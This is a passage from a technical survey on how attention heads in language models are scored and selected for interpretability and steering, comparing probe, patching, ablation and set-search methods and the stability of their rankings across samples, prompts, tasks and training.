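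Tang and colleagues removed up to thirty heads in the order of each ranking and measured the damage to both kinds of report. Removing heads ranked on natural values did a larger share of the possible damage to reports of injected values than removing heads ranked on injected values did to reports of natural values. Jaccard similarity, which measures the overlap between the rankings, can't show this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions.

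One reason may be that the injected signal depends on fewer heads. To count them without choosing a K, Tang and colleagues used the effective number of heads. With $s_h$ for the effect of removing head $h$, it is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_h s_h\right)^2}{\sum_h s_h^2}$$

This number is 10 if ten heads have equal effects and the rest have none, and 1 if a single head accounts for the whole effect. It was lower for injected values than for natural ones when only heads whose removal made the reports worse were counted. Some of the most important heads for injected values attended to the neuron's token only when the neuron's activation was unusually high or low.

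A ranking based on large artificial edits could therefore favour heads that react to abnormal activations over heads that carry the property in ordinary text. This might help with steering, since strong edits also produce abnormal activations. But the model's training included injected values from ten times the neuron's natural range, which may have created the heads that react to abnormal activations. The result may not apply to a model trained without such injections.

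### What a head represents and what it does

Agreement is much weaker between scores for the information a head carries and scores for its effect on the model's output. Yan and Yao found a rank correlation close to zero between probe accuracy and the effect of zero ablation, but they compared only the quarter of heads with the most accurate probes. A literature search found no study that directly compares probe accuracy with patching effects across all of a model's heads.

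The closest match is *Causality ≠ Invariance*, which compares patching with a concept score. The experiment covers seven relations between words, such as opposites and cause and effect, each in three prompt formats: questions in English, questions in another language, and multiple choice. For every pair of prompts, the researchers measure the cosine similarity of a head's outputs. The head's score is the rank correlation between these similarities and whether the two prompts share a relation:

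$$S(l,h) = \rho\Big(\cos\big(z(x_i), z(x_j)\big),\; \mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Big)$$

Here $c_i$ is the relation in prompt $x_i$, and the indicator is 1 if the relations match and 0 otherwise. A high score means the head's outputs group by relation regardless of format. The table gives the number of heads near the top of both rankings, with the number expected by chance in brackets.

| Model | Heads in the model | Shared in top 20 | Shared in top 50 | Shared in top 100 |
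|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 1 (0.4) | 12 (2.4) | 28 (9.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 4 (0.5) | 15 (3.2) | 39 (12.8) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5,120 | 0 (0.1) | 1 (0.5) | 6 (2.0) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5,120 | 1 (0.1) | 3 (0.5) | 13 (2.0) |

The two rankings' top 100s share three to seven times as many heads as expected by chance, but never more than 39. The very highest-ranked heads barely overlap. Averaged over each layer, the two scores peak at similar depths, which probably explains part of the overlap beyond chance. Patching outputs from one format into another found the same causal heads as patching within a single format, so the mismatch is not just a result of single-format patching.

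The concept score is an imperfect proxy for probe accuracy. A head could have perfect probe accuracy but a low concept score, because a probe needs only one direction that separates the classes, while the concept score is high only if the relation strongly affects how similar the outputs are overall.

Pinier and colleagues extended this comparison to 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models had to complete abstract patterns, such as a sequence of words in the form AAABAAA, where the next word is B. They gave each head a patching score, a concept score and a brain score. The brain score measured whether the patterns a head represented similarly also produced similar electrical activity over the front of the brain in people doing a version of the task.

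The brain score had almost no relation to the patching score, with a rank correlation that averaged 0.017 and never exceeded 0.08. Its rank correlation with the concept score averaged 0.10, but was positive in every Llama model and every base Qwen model and negative in every instruction-tuned Qwen model. Two scores that agree in one model family may therefore not agree in another. The brain score is also likely to be noisy, since it rests on only 28 pairs of patterns, and noise pulls correlations toward zero.

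Pinier and colleagues compared the rankings' effects by zeroing more and more heads in the order of each score. Where the gap was largest, zeroing heads in the patching order lowered accuracy by 42.6 percentage points more than zeroing the same number of random heads. The largest gaps for the concept and brain orders were 20.7 and 12.8 points, and both took more heads to reach. The concept order lowered accuracy more than random zeroing in all 17 models. So the heads that best represent the pattern do affect the answer, though less than the heads that patching finds. But the random heads came from anywhere in the model, so some of the concept order's effect may be due to which layers its heads are in.

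In the same study, two scores were correlated but had few top heads in common. In Llama-3.1-70B, the concept score had a rank correlation of 0.45 with a repetition score, which measures how closely a head's attention follows the repeated symbols in a pattern. But the top 130 heads for repetition and the top 150 for concept shared only nine, a Jaccard similarity of 0.03. Two sets of these sizes drawn at random from the whole model would share about four. The repetition heads lie in layers 16 to 35 and the concept heads in layers 22 to 39. If each set were drawn at random from its own layer range, they would share about 12, so the nine shared heads are no evidence that the rankings agree on anything beyond depth.

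Attention patterns were also a poor guide to causal importance, and a score based on them would have ranked useful and useless heads together. Many heads attended to the symbol that appears only once, such as the B in AAABAAA, which is often the right answer. The heads with the highest patching scores also tended to attend to that symbol when it was the answer. But removing the heads that best fit this pattern first usually did less damage than removing heads at random.

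### Necessary heads and transferable states

Even among causal tests, a head can pass one and fail another. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) distinguishes whether information can be read from a head, whether the model needs the head, and whether the head's output can carry a computation into another prompt. The tests used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and five kinds of question, including arithmetic and date and time calculations.

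Quirke ranked heads by how much zeroing them hurt performance on one kind of question, minus the most it hurt performance on any other kind, and selected up to five heads for each kind. A classifier could identify the kind of question from the top five heads' combined output with 76% to 93% accuracy. The chosen heads were thus both necessary and informative, but this does not show that the two criteria rank heads alike, because many unselected heads might be just as informative.

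Quirke then patched head outputs between prompts that asked for different operations. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, patching a head's output from a prompt about adding times into one about subtracting them raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21. But a control patch from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34, so the effect was not specific to addition. Restoring the zeroed head's original output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage. The model evidently needed something from this head while reading the prompt, but the patch gave no evidence that it was a reusable instruction to add.

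Quirke's main table has eight heads or sets of heads with this kind of repair, and none passed the transfer test. In each case, the patch had little effect, pushed the answer the wrong way, or had about the same effect as a control patch. The evidence for a general rule is weaker because the full test covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and question type. Every head also came from a ranking by necessity, so the test may have missed heads with transferable outputs.

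The test may also have been too hard to pass, because Quirke's patches had to overcome an explicit instruction. A function vector known to carry a task raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but the rate stayed at 0% when the prompt named the opposite task. A head that failed the test might still work for steering when the prompt doesn't contradict the edit.

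These results are consistent with the difference between Todd and colleagues' patching score, which tests whether heads are sufficient, and ablation, which tests whether they are necessary. In Pinier and colleagues' experiments, removing the heads with high patching scores did the most damage, so those heads were also necessary as a group. Quirke's heads show that being necessary doesn't guarantee transfer.

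### Layers or exact heads

Different scores select the same heads mainly when they estimate the effect of the same kind of intervention. Attribution patching and exact patching agree, at least on the top-ranked heads and in models where the gradient approximation is accurate. Patching scores computed with different metrics also largely agree. Ablation scores for natural and injected signals agree too, but less closely.

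Scores for what a head represents agree with causal scores mainly on which layers matter. This is expected if a model builds up a property over its early layers and uses it some layers before the output, since both kinds of score should then peak in between. Ranking heads by a probe or concept score may therefore identify the right layers but still favor heads in them whose copy of the property the model doesn't use.

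The literature search found no measurement of the overlap between heads chosen by learned scalings and heads chosen by probes or patching. Learned gates passed an ablation check in the model they were trained in, but that check tests the gates' effects, not how many heads they share with another ranking. The evidence on direct logit attribution also covers effects rather than overlap. The method steered about as well as gradient times activation on conflicting instructions, but similar effects don't establish that two methods chose the same heads. In Dura and colleagues' ablations, sets that differed in about half their heads or more had similar effects.

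## How stable the rankings are

Calculating the same score twice can produce two different lists of heads. The list may change with the examples, the value that replaces a head's output, the wording of the prompts, the task, or further training of the model. Each of these affects some scores more than others.

### Sampling error in probe accuracy

Suppose a head's probe would be right on a proportion $p$ of all possible examples. On $n$ independent validation examples, the number it gets right has a binomial distribution with variance $np(1-p)$. Taking the square root and dividing by $n$ gives the standard error of the measured accuracy:

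$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a probe with 80% accuracy, the standard error is 8.9 percentage points with 20 validation examples and 1.2 points with 1,200. ITI validates its probes on about 1,200 examples, so its best head's accuracy of 83.3% has a standard error of about 1.1 points. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, the joint probe on all heads was 1.1 points more accurate than that head, a difference of about one standard error.

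These figures are optimistic because several TruthfulQA examples share each question. If researchers split the data by question, the validation examples come from only about 163 questions. In the extreme case, where a probe gets a question's answers all right or all wrong, the standard error at 80% accuracy is 3.1 percentage points. Very small validation sets are even less reliable. With 20 examples, about six of 1,024 uninformative heads would reach 80% accuracy by chance.

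Selecting the top K heads amounts to setting a cut-off. Suppose it falls at 80%. The table gives a head's approximate chance of selection.

| Head's true accuracy | 1,200 validation examples | 20 validation examples |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | Over 99% | 67% |
| 82% | 96% | 59% |
| 81% | 81% | 54% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 79% | 19% | 46% |
| 78% | 4% | 41% |

When many heads have accuracies within a point or two of each other, mostly chance determines which of them make up the lower part of the top K. If there are 20 heads per percentage point near the cut-off, the top 48 heads in two rankings from separate sets of 1,200 examples would differ in about 13 heads. Heads tend to be wrong on the same examples, so their measured accuracies rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.7 between their errors, only about seven heads would differ.

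Replacing one head with another may make little difference for detection. *HalluTracer* reports only a narrow gap between using the top-ranked head in each layer and using a random one. The choice may matter more for steering, because two heads can have the same probe accuracy even if later layers use only one of them.

Tied scores can make rankings look more stable than they are. With 20 validation examples, accuracy has only 21 possible values, so many heads must share one. If the code breaks ties by a head's position in the model, two runs may agree only because both use the same order. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* demonstrates this with two versions of a small transformer trained on logic proofs. Their top-ten lists overlapped heavily under a fixed tie-breaking rule and far less under random tie-breaking. Those scores came from circuit extraction,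 but tied probe accuracies would cause the same problem.

### Sampling error in causal scores

Patching and ablation scores are averages over prompts. If a head's effect has standard deviation $s$ across prompts, the average over $n$ prompts has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this spread for connections between components rather than whole heads. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half the mean under exact patching. Under attribution patching, which estimates the effect from gradients, it often exceeded the mean. Over 100 prompts, the standard error would then be about 5% of the mean for exact patching and over 10% for attribution patching. Gradient estimates therefore add sampling noise as well as the approximation errors described earlier.

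One test of stability used bootstrapping, in which circuits are selected again on new datasets of the same size, drawn from the original with replacement. Across three small models and three tasks, the sets of connections from different resamples had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56. Sets of heads are probably more stable, since two circuits can use the same heads but connect them differently.

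In one test on whole heads, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* found a very stable ranking. It ranked the 144 heads of GPT-2 small by zero ablation on two separate halves of 200 prompts, in which the model had to complete a repeated sequence of four words. The rank correlation between the halves was 0.974. The prompts all had the same form, so more varied text would probably give a noisier ranking.

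The rankings also depend on the output measure. GPT-2 small answered 99.5% of these prompts correctly, so removing a head could lower the probability of the right answer without changing any answer. Heads with different effects on the log-probability could therefore tie on accuracy. Scores that subtract one effect from another are also less stable. The top five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.139 more on this task than on arithmetic, but by only 0.056 more in a larger rerun. Quirke's ranking could have the same weakness, because it subtracts the damage to other kinds of question.

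A better gradient estimate can remove some of the noise. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, move the input in small steps from $x^0$ to $x^m$, its contrasting version. Applied to a head output, their score is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \nabla_z M(x^k)\cdot\big(z(x^{k+1}) - z(x^k)\big)$$

Wu and colleagues' score weights the gradient at each step by how far the head's output moves in that step. Integrated gradients weights every step equally, even one in which the output barely moves. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts and compared the connections each method selected. The overlaps were at least as high for their score as for integrated gradients.

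Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, derive how large a gap in scores guarantees the right list. For $N$ heads and $n$ independent prompt pairs, a ranking by direct logit attribution recovers the true top $m$ heads with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the true scores of heads $m$ and $m+1$ differ by more than

$$2\nu\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2N/\delta)}{n}}$$

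Here $\nu$ bounds the spread of each head's score across prompts, and equals the standard deviation if the scores are normally distributed. For 384 heads, 100 pairs and a probability of 95%, the gap must be at least 0.88 standard deviations. This condition is conservative because it has to cover every head at once. Adjacent heads in a long ranking will rarely be that far apart, so a researcher can seldom guarantee the exact top K.

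### Selection frequency

Bootstrapping can also show which individual heads to trust. The method, called stability selection, comes from Meinshausen and Bühlmann, according to *RobustModelMaker* (2026), a paper on machine learning for scientific data. Applied to heads, it draws $B$ bootstrap samples, repeats the whole selection on each, and counts how often each head makes the list. If $T^{(b)}$ is the set selected from sample $b$, the selection frequency of head $h$ is

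$$\pi_h = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}\big[h \in T^{(b)}\big]$$

A head far above the cut-off has a frequency near 1, while one at the cut-off has a frequency of about 0.5. *RobustModelMaker* keeps features with a frequency of at least 0.7 by default.

For probe accuracy, the data should be split into training and validation sets before resampling. Otherwise copies of the same example land in both sets and inflate the accuracy. If several examples share a question, the resampling should draw whole questions. The model has to run only once, since the probes can be refitted on stored head outputs. Ablation and patching take even less work, because a researcher can store each head's effect on each prompt and recompute the averages. Learned scalings need a full training run for every resample.

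A confound such as answer length can raise the same heads' rankings in every resample, so a head with a high selection frequency may still be a poor place to edit.

*ObserverBench* (2026) accounts for uncertainty in the measured effects when selecting heads. The researchers shortlisted 32 of a model's 784 heads by their attention patterns, measured the effect of ablating each one, and chose eight by the lower end of a bootstrap interval for that effect. This rule favours heads with moderate, consistent effects over heads with larger but erratic ones. On 256 new prompts, ablating the eight heads reduced the model's preference for the target answer much more than ablating similar heads from the same layers.

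The analyst's settings can also change the list. *CIRCUS* (2026) counts how often each part of a circuit survives across a range of settings, and sorts the parts into core, contingent and noise. These frequencies depend on which settings the analyst includes. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard similarity is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Their own average was 0.56.

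### The replacement value

Ablation scores depend on what replaces the head's output. In 2026 another independent researcher looked for the head that activates one sparse autoencoder feature in Gemma-2-2B. The feature responds to the second occurrence of a repeated word. The table gives the change in the feature's activation after ablating single heads in the same layer.

| Head | Replaced with zero | Replaced with its mean |
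|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | About 0% | +14% |

Zero ablation identifies only head 3 as driving the feature, while mean ablation identifies none of these heads. This is probably because head 3 adds a nearly constant vector that the feature depends on, or because an output of zero, which never occurred in training, disrupts the model. For a second feature, ablating head 6 reduced the activation by about 30% with either method, so the choice between them doesn't always matter. This small experiment covered one layer and measured features inside the model rather than its answers.

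The same problem affects scores related to zero ablation, including gradient times activation and the early stages of learned scaling. Adding a constant to a head's output and cancelling it in the next layer's input can change these scores, but it doesn't change probe accuracy, activation differences or attribution patching scores computed with contrastive inputs.

### Prompt format and order

Li, Khargonekar and Shen show how much the order of a prompt's contents can matter. They gave Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads, a list of 200 B's and C's followed by 50 A's. They then asked it for one of two words, "various" or "successful", neither of which was correct. They measured how the model's preference between the words changed when the number of B's rose from 50 to 150, and selected up to 12 heads that together accounted for this change.

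| Order of the letters | Heads selected | Agreement across random seeds |
|---|---|---|
| All B's first | 1 | Identical in five runs |
| All C's first | 12 | Identical in five runs |
| Alternating | 3 | Identical in five runs |
| Random | 6 to 8 | Jaccard similarity of 0.56 to 0.86 between three runs |

Perfect agreement between runs with the same fixed order is weak evidence of stability, because those runs use the same prompts. Random orders give new prompts in each run, and the similarity then fell as low as 0.556. This is still far above chance, since two random sets of this size would rarely share even one head.

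Changing the order made more difference than changing the seed. The single head for "B's first" is not among the 12 for "C's first", and the alternating order shares only two heads with those 12. Different heads can still have similar effects. Patching the 12 "C's first" heads on "B's first" prompts reproduced the change in preference with a score of 0.96, where 1 is an exact match and 0 is no better than no patch. The single "B's first" head scored only 0.13 on "C's first" prompts. Part of this gap comes from comparing 12 heads with one, but even with eight heads for each order, scores for transfer between orders ranged from −0.84 to 0.89.

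The selected heads also depended on the answer words. When the researchers repeated the selection with "yes" and "no", the new sets had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.61 with the original ones. The average fell to 0.24 with "cat" and "dog". For that pair, ablating the original heads removed 38% of the change in preference, while ablating the newly selected heads removed 64%. This instability should be greatest for patching, gradient and direct-contribution scores that measure the logits of particular tokens. Probes don't need answer tokens, but changing the format still changes the activations they are trained on.

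Some of the heads' influence carried over from letter prompts to ordinary sentences. The task was to decide which of two states, such as open or closed, had more reports supporting it. Ablating eight heads selected on letter prompts with yes/no answers lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Ablating heads selected on the sentences themselves lowered it by 15.2 points, and ablating random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points.

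Evidence is mixed on whether rewording prompts changes the circuit found. Wu and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects in sentences built from several templates. The templates fell into two groups, and the circuits from one group shared almost no connections with those from the other. Méloux and colleagues paraphrased prompts for two other tasks and found an average Jaccard similarity of 0.80 between circuits. However, they averaged over whole datasets, which can hide differences between templates, while Wu and colleagues searched for a circuit in each prompt separately.

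Average head scores on one template are a poor guide to scores on another, even with more data from the same template. In one example from Wu and colleagues, patching a circuit that promoted plural verbs on one prompt promoted singular verbs on another. It is safer to score heads separately for each template and look for those that rank high in all of them.

Different prompts can favour different heads even when the task and format stay the same. Dura and colleagues selected about 12 heads for each of 32 word problems, and their selections covered 89 to 99 different heads in total, depending on the metric and the source of the patches. Choosing 12 heads at random for each problem would cover about 230 of the model's 336 heads. Some heads therefore recur more often than chance would predict, but the list from one problem poorly predicts the list from another.

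### The task and the number of examples

*Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) ranked the 4,608 heads of OPT-66B by gradient times activation on 14 tasks, with zero, one or five worked examples in the prompt. For the same task, the rank correlation between these settings averaged only 0.37 to 0.41.

Rankings for different tasks could agree even less. The correlation between the rankings for ReCoRD, a reading task, and each of two commonsense tasks was 0.13. Yet the top 30% of heads for ReCoRD overlapped by 71% and 76% with the top 30% for the commonsense tasks, compared with 30% expected by chance. These figures are hard to reconcile, because a 71% overlap alone would produce a rank correlation of about 0.37 unless the order within the top and bottom groups was partly reversed.

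*Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports closer agreement between rankings in newer models, including two Qwen3 models. It ranks heads by the size of their gradients at the start of training on mathematics, coding and instruction-following. The rankings differed more between tasks than between repeated calculations for the same task, but the differences were small overall. Training only the top half of the heads generally worked better than training a random half.

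Both studies test broad selections and score heads without regard to the sign of their effect. A head that matters for general fluency can rank high on every task, which makes the rankings look stable without identifying where to intervene to steer a particular behaviour. Heads chosen for another task often did worse in Yin and colleagues' transfer tests, which are more relevant to such steering.

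### Retraining and fine-tuning

Training the same architecture again from a different random start produces different heads. The numbering alone makes a direct comparison impossible, since swapping two heads in a layer leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, therefore matched heads by their attention patterns. Let $A_h(x)$ be the attention weights of head $h$ on prompt $x$, written as one long vector. Its stability is

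$$S_h = \operatorname*{mean}_{r}\; \max_{h'}\; \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\; \cos\big(A_h(x),\, A^{(r)}_{h'}(x)\big)$$

where $r$ runs over the other trained copies and $h'$ over the heads in the same layer of copy $r$. They trained 50 copies of most of their 26 model designs and five copies of the largest, which had 124 million parameters.

Middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer model, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Longer prompts lowered stability further, while training with weight decay raised it in the deeper models. Heads in early and late layers also resembled others in their own layer more closely, which may partly explain their higher stability, since almost any of them could serve as a good match.

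This instability matters for claims about a kind of head, such as the Style Modulation Heads of Izawa and colleagues. Finding such heads in one trained model does not establish that they would appear, or appear in the same layer, if the model were trained again. The instability matters much less for steering one fixed model, whose heads stay the same. Bali and colleagues also found the residual stream more stable than the heads, though they used a different similarity measure for each.

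Fine-tuning starts from existing weights, so heads keep their positions and may keep their roles. *Circuit Claims* cites 2024 work by Prakash and colleagues in which circuits for tracking entities persisted through fine-tuning. Das's experiments provide more direct evidence about head scores, because heads ranked on text models also steered the audio models built from them. How far this generalises depends on how much the later training changes the weights. Pinier and colleagues' results hint that fine-tuning can alter some rankings, since the weak correlation between their concept and brain scores changed sign between base and instruction-tuned Qwen models.

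Comparisons of attention heads before and after fine-tuning should cover the full ranking as well as the selected heads. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same test to both versions of a model to find induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The number of heads selected depends on the shape of each model's score curve, so the two lists can differ in length even if the order of the heads is unchanged.

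No published study appears to compare probe, patching and learned-scaling rankings before and after the same fine-tuning. For most scores, ranking the heads again on the fine-tuned model takes far less computation than the fine-tuning did, so there is little reason to rely on the old ranking.

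## Ranking single heads versus choosing a set

Even a perfectly stable ranking can produce a poor set of heads, because most scores rate each head alone, whereas a steering method usually edits K heads at once. If the heads' effects are additive, the K heads with the best individual scores form the best set of K. Otherwise, the best set may leave out highly ranked heads and include heads that score zero.

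### When effects do not add

Let $f(S)$ be the size of the effect on the output when an experimenter intervenes on every head in a set $S$. The interaction between heads $i$ and $j$ is

$$I(i,j) = f(\{i,j\}) - f(\{i\}) - f(\{j\})$$

Suppose heads A and B both supply the right answer and either one is enough. Ablating either alone changes nothing, but ablating both lowers the answer's logit by 3. Ablating an unrelated head, C, alone lowers it by 0.5, and ablating another, D, alone lowers it by 0.4.

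In a second model, patching either head E or head F alone raises the log-probability of the wanted response by 2, but patching both also raises it by only 2. Patching head G adds 1 by a separate route.

| Case | Top two by individual score | Their joint effect | Best pair | Its joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each head covers for the other (ablation) | C and D | 0.9 | A and B | 3 |
| Two heads duplicate each other (patching) | E and F | 2 | E and G | 3 |

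The interaction is +3 for A and B, and −2 for E and F. The same two heads can have a positive interaction under ablation and a negative one under patching. In the earlier verse example, ablating one head has no effect, and patching both has no more effect than patching one.

*Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured the joint effects of pairs of heads from three layers of GPT-2 small. Some differed markedly from the sum of the heads' individual effects.

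Steering vectors can interact too. Edits in the same layer add in the residual stream, but later layers may respond less to the second edit than to the first. An edit in an early layer also changes the input of every later head, including those the method edits next.

### Self-repair

Later parts of a model often compensate when an experimenter removes an earlier one. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model that completed factual statements. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, and measured every layer's direct contribution to the top token's logit before and after.

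In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to that logit, and late feed-forward layers, which had been pushing the logit down, pushed it down less. For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than losing its direct contribution alone would, even though ablation also deprives later layers of information. The model's training hadn't used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, so training with parts missing doesn't explain the effect.

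Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, repeated the test on single heads and ordinary text. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DLA}$$

where $\Delta\text{DLA}$ is the change in the head's direct logit attribution. If a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. The ablation score then reflects less than half of the head's direct contribution.

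They found self-repair in several model families, in many heads of the later layers. The repair was usually partial but varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct contributions, the effect of ablation had no clear relation to the size of the contribution. A ranking by ablation can therefore place such heads far too low, and averaging over prompts doesn't correct the error, because repair is positive on average.

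Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head tends to shorten the stream, and that enlarges everything left in it. If the divisor changes from $s$ to $s'$,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{s}{s'}\,\Delta\text{DLA}$$

If the logit is 15, the ratio $s/s'$ is 1.02 and the lost contribution is 0.5, the logit falls by only $0.51 - 0.30 = 0.21$. The same formula holds for the difference between two logits. A difference of 2 falls by 0.47, so a score based on logit differences largely avoids this part of the problem. Zero ablation shortened the stream more consistently than replacing the head's output with other outputs did.

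A low score caused by self-repair is still correct for someone who plans to ablate only that head. It is misleading for someone who will also ablate the backups, or who wants to know whether the head could add a property.

### Finding the heads that feed other heads

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, prevent later heads from compensating while they score the earlier ones. Their aim is not steering. They want to convert most of a model's heads to a cheaper form of attention and need to know which ones must keep the full form. For this they use pairs of long prompts that differ only in a hidden value, such as a number, which the model has to retrieve:

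1. Patch each head's output from the altered prompt into the original one, while holding the outputs of all later attention layers at their original values. Heads with a large effect on the answer are "receivers".
2. For each earlier head, change only the part of the receivers' input that comes from that head, and measure the effect on the answer. Heads with a large effect are "senders".
3. Treat the senders as receivers and repeat until no new heads appear. For retrieval, this took about two rounds.
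4. Score each head by its larger effect, as receiver or sender, multiplied by the share of retrieval tests in which that effect passes a threshold.

The second step can find early heads that direct logit attribution misses. In Qwen3-1.7B, knocking out about 1% of the heads, taken in order of this score, made retrieval collapse, while knocking out random heads did far less damage.

Tan and colleagues also kept full attention in a quarter of the heads, converted the rest and retrained the model. On texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, single-item retrieval was 98.7% accurate when the selected heads kept full attention, 87.1% with random heads spread evenly over the layers, and 59.4% with random heads chosen without regard to layer. They did not test the receivers alone, so the gain from tracing senders is unknown. Their final selection is still a top-K list, which can include two heads with the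 same function. They acknowledge that redundancy can lower individual scores, and they rely on the selected group more than on the exact ranks.

### Searching over whole sets

Greedy selection chooses heads by what they add to a set. It starts with the best single head, then repeatedly tests each remaining head with the set and adds the one that raises the joint effect most. This avoids duplicates, so in the second example above it picks E and then G, because F adds nothing to E. But it can miss backups. In the first example, it picks C and then D, because neither A nor B has any effect until the other is removed. Greedy selection is also slow, since choosing 48 of 1,024 heads takes about 48,000 joint tests, compared with 1,024 tests to rank heads individually.

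Yan and colleagues optimise the whole set at once. Each head gets a mask value $m_h$ between 0 and 1, which mixes its attention weights on the original prompt with those on a contrasting prompt. A value of 1 means full replacement. The search has four steps:

1. Start every mask value at 0.5.
2. Run the model with the mixed attention weights and measure the effect $\ell(m)$.
3. Adjust all the mask values together by gradient descent to lower the loss

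$$\frac{1}{1+\ell(m)} + \lambda_1 \sum_h m_h + \lambda_2 \sum_h m_h(1-m_h)$$

4. Raise both penalties gradually, and stop when no more than K heads have a value above 0.5.

The first penalty removes heads, and the second pushes the values toward 0 or 1, so that rounding them at the end changes little.

Starting each $m$ at 0.5 lets the search find backup heads. Suppose that partly replacing A and B lowers the logit by $3\,m_A m_B$. The slope with respect to $m_A$ is then $3\,m_B$. This is zero in the ordinary model but 1.5 at the start of the search, three times the slope for C. LoFiT also trains its scalings together, but it starts them near the ordinary model, where A and B have almost no gradient.

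The tests used sentences such as "The technician told the customer that she", with "he" in the contrasting prompt. One continuation fits the gender stereotype ("could pay with cash") and one goes against it ("had completed the repair"). The effect is the relative increase in the ratio of the second continuation's probability to the first's, so 0.4 means a 40% increase. The table gives results for sets containing 20% of the heads, with running times in brackets, in minutes. WinoBias and WinoGender are two collections of such sentences.

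| Model and data | Best of 1,000 random sets | Top K | Greedy | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, WinoBias | 0.096 (10) | 0.111 (1.5) | 0.116 (68) | 0.115 (2.6) |
| GPT-2 medium, WinoBias | 0.247 (21) | 0.378 (8.2) | 0.406 (1,002) | 0.394 (5.3) |
| GPT-2 medium, WinoGender | 0.153 (7.2) | 0.201 (2.8) | 0.224 (357) | 0.218 (1.6) |
| GPT-2 XL, WinoBias | 0.393 (65) | 0.531 (63) | – | 0.563 (11) |
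| Qwen3-1.7B, WinoBias | 0.073 (75) | 0.090 (32) | – | 0.094 (9.4) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, WinoBias | 0.326 (51) | 0.358 (27) | – | 1.007 (5.8) |

The mask came close to greedy selection in a small fraction of the time. Its advantage over the top K was usually modest, between 1% and 10% at this set size in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and data. The exception was Llama-3.2-1B on WinoBias, where the mask's effect was nearly three times that of the top K. Individual scores also failed in that model on WinoGender, where extending the top-K set from 10% to 40% of the heads lowered the effect from 0.450 to 0.366. At 10%, however, the top K beat the mask on WinoGender (0.450 to 0.366), the only such case in the comparison.

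On GPT-2 small and WinoBias, the set chosen by the mask had a Jaccard similarity of 0.64 with the greedy set and 0.44 with the top-K set. For sets of about 29 heads, that means it shared roughly 23 heads with the greedy set and 18 with the top-K set. The paper also reports that the mask's set and the greedy set differ by only three heads, which would make their similarity about 0.8. The top-K set's effect was just 3% to 4% smaller than that of the mask's set, even though they shared only about 60% of their heads, which suggests that many different sets can do almost equally well.

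The running times overstate the mask's speed advantage. Yan and colleagues scored individual heads by exact patching, which takes far longer than attribution patching. They also searched over penalty settings, so the mask's total running time is longer than reported if the reported times cover a single run.

### Ablation and patching together

Li, Khargonekar and Shen combine several tests in balanced utility causal selection (BUC), the procedure behind their letter-counting experiments. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the model's preference between two answer words when the prompt contains 150 B's instead of 50. For a set of heads $H$, BUC calculates

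$$\text{removal} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{ablated}}|}{|\Delta|} \qquad\quad \text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{ablated}}$ is what remains of the change after zeroing the heads, and $\Gamma$ is the change produced by patching in their mean outputs from the other count. BUC averages recovery over both patching directions, then averages the result with removal. If $\Delta = 2$, ablation leaves 0.5, and the patches produce changes of 1.6 and 2.6, then removal is 0.75 and the recoveries are 0.8 and 0.7. The second recovery is below 1 because the patch overshoots $\Delta$, and the final score is 0.75.

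For Pythia-410M, the selection runs in three stages:

1. Rank all 384 heads by how much their direct logit attribution changes with the count, and keep 192.
2. Calculate the combined score for each head alone, and keep 48.
3. Build the final set from these by greedy selection.

Patching in both directions can keep a backup pair from being eliminated at the second stage. Zeroing either head, or patching it in one direction, has no effect, but patching it in the other direction produces the whole change, so each head scores 0.25 instead of zero.

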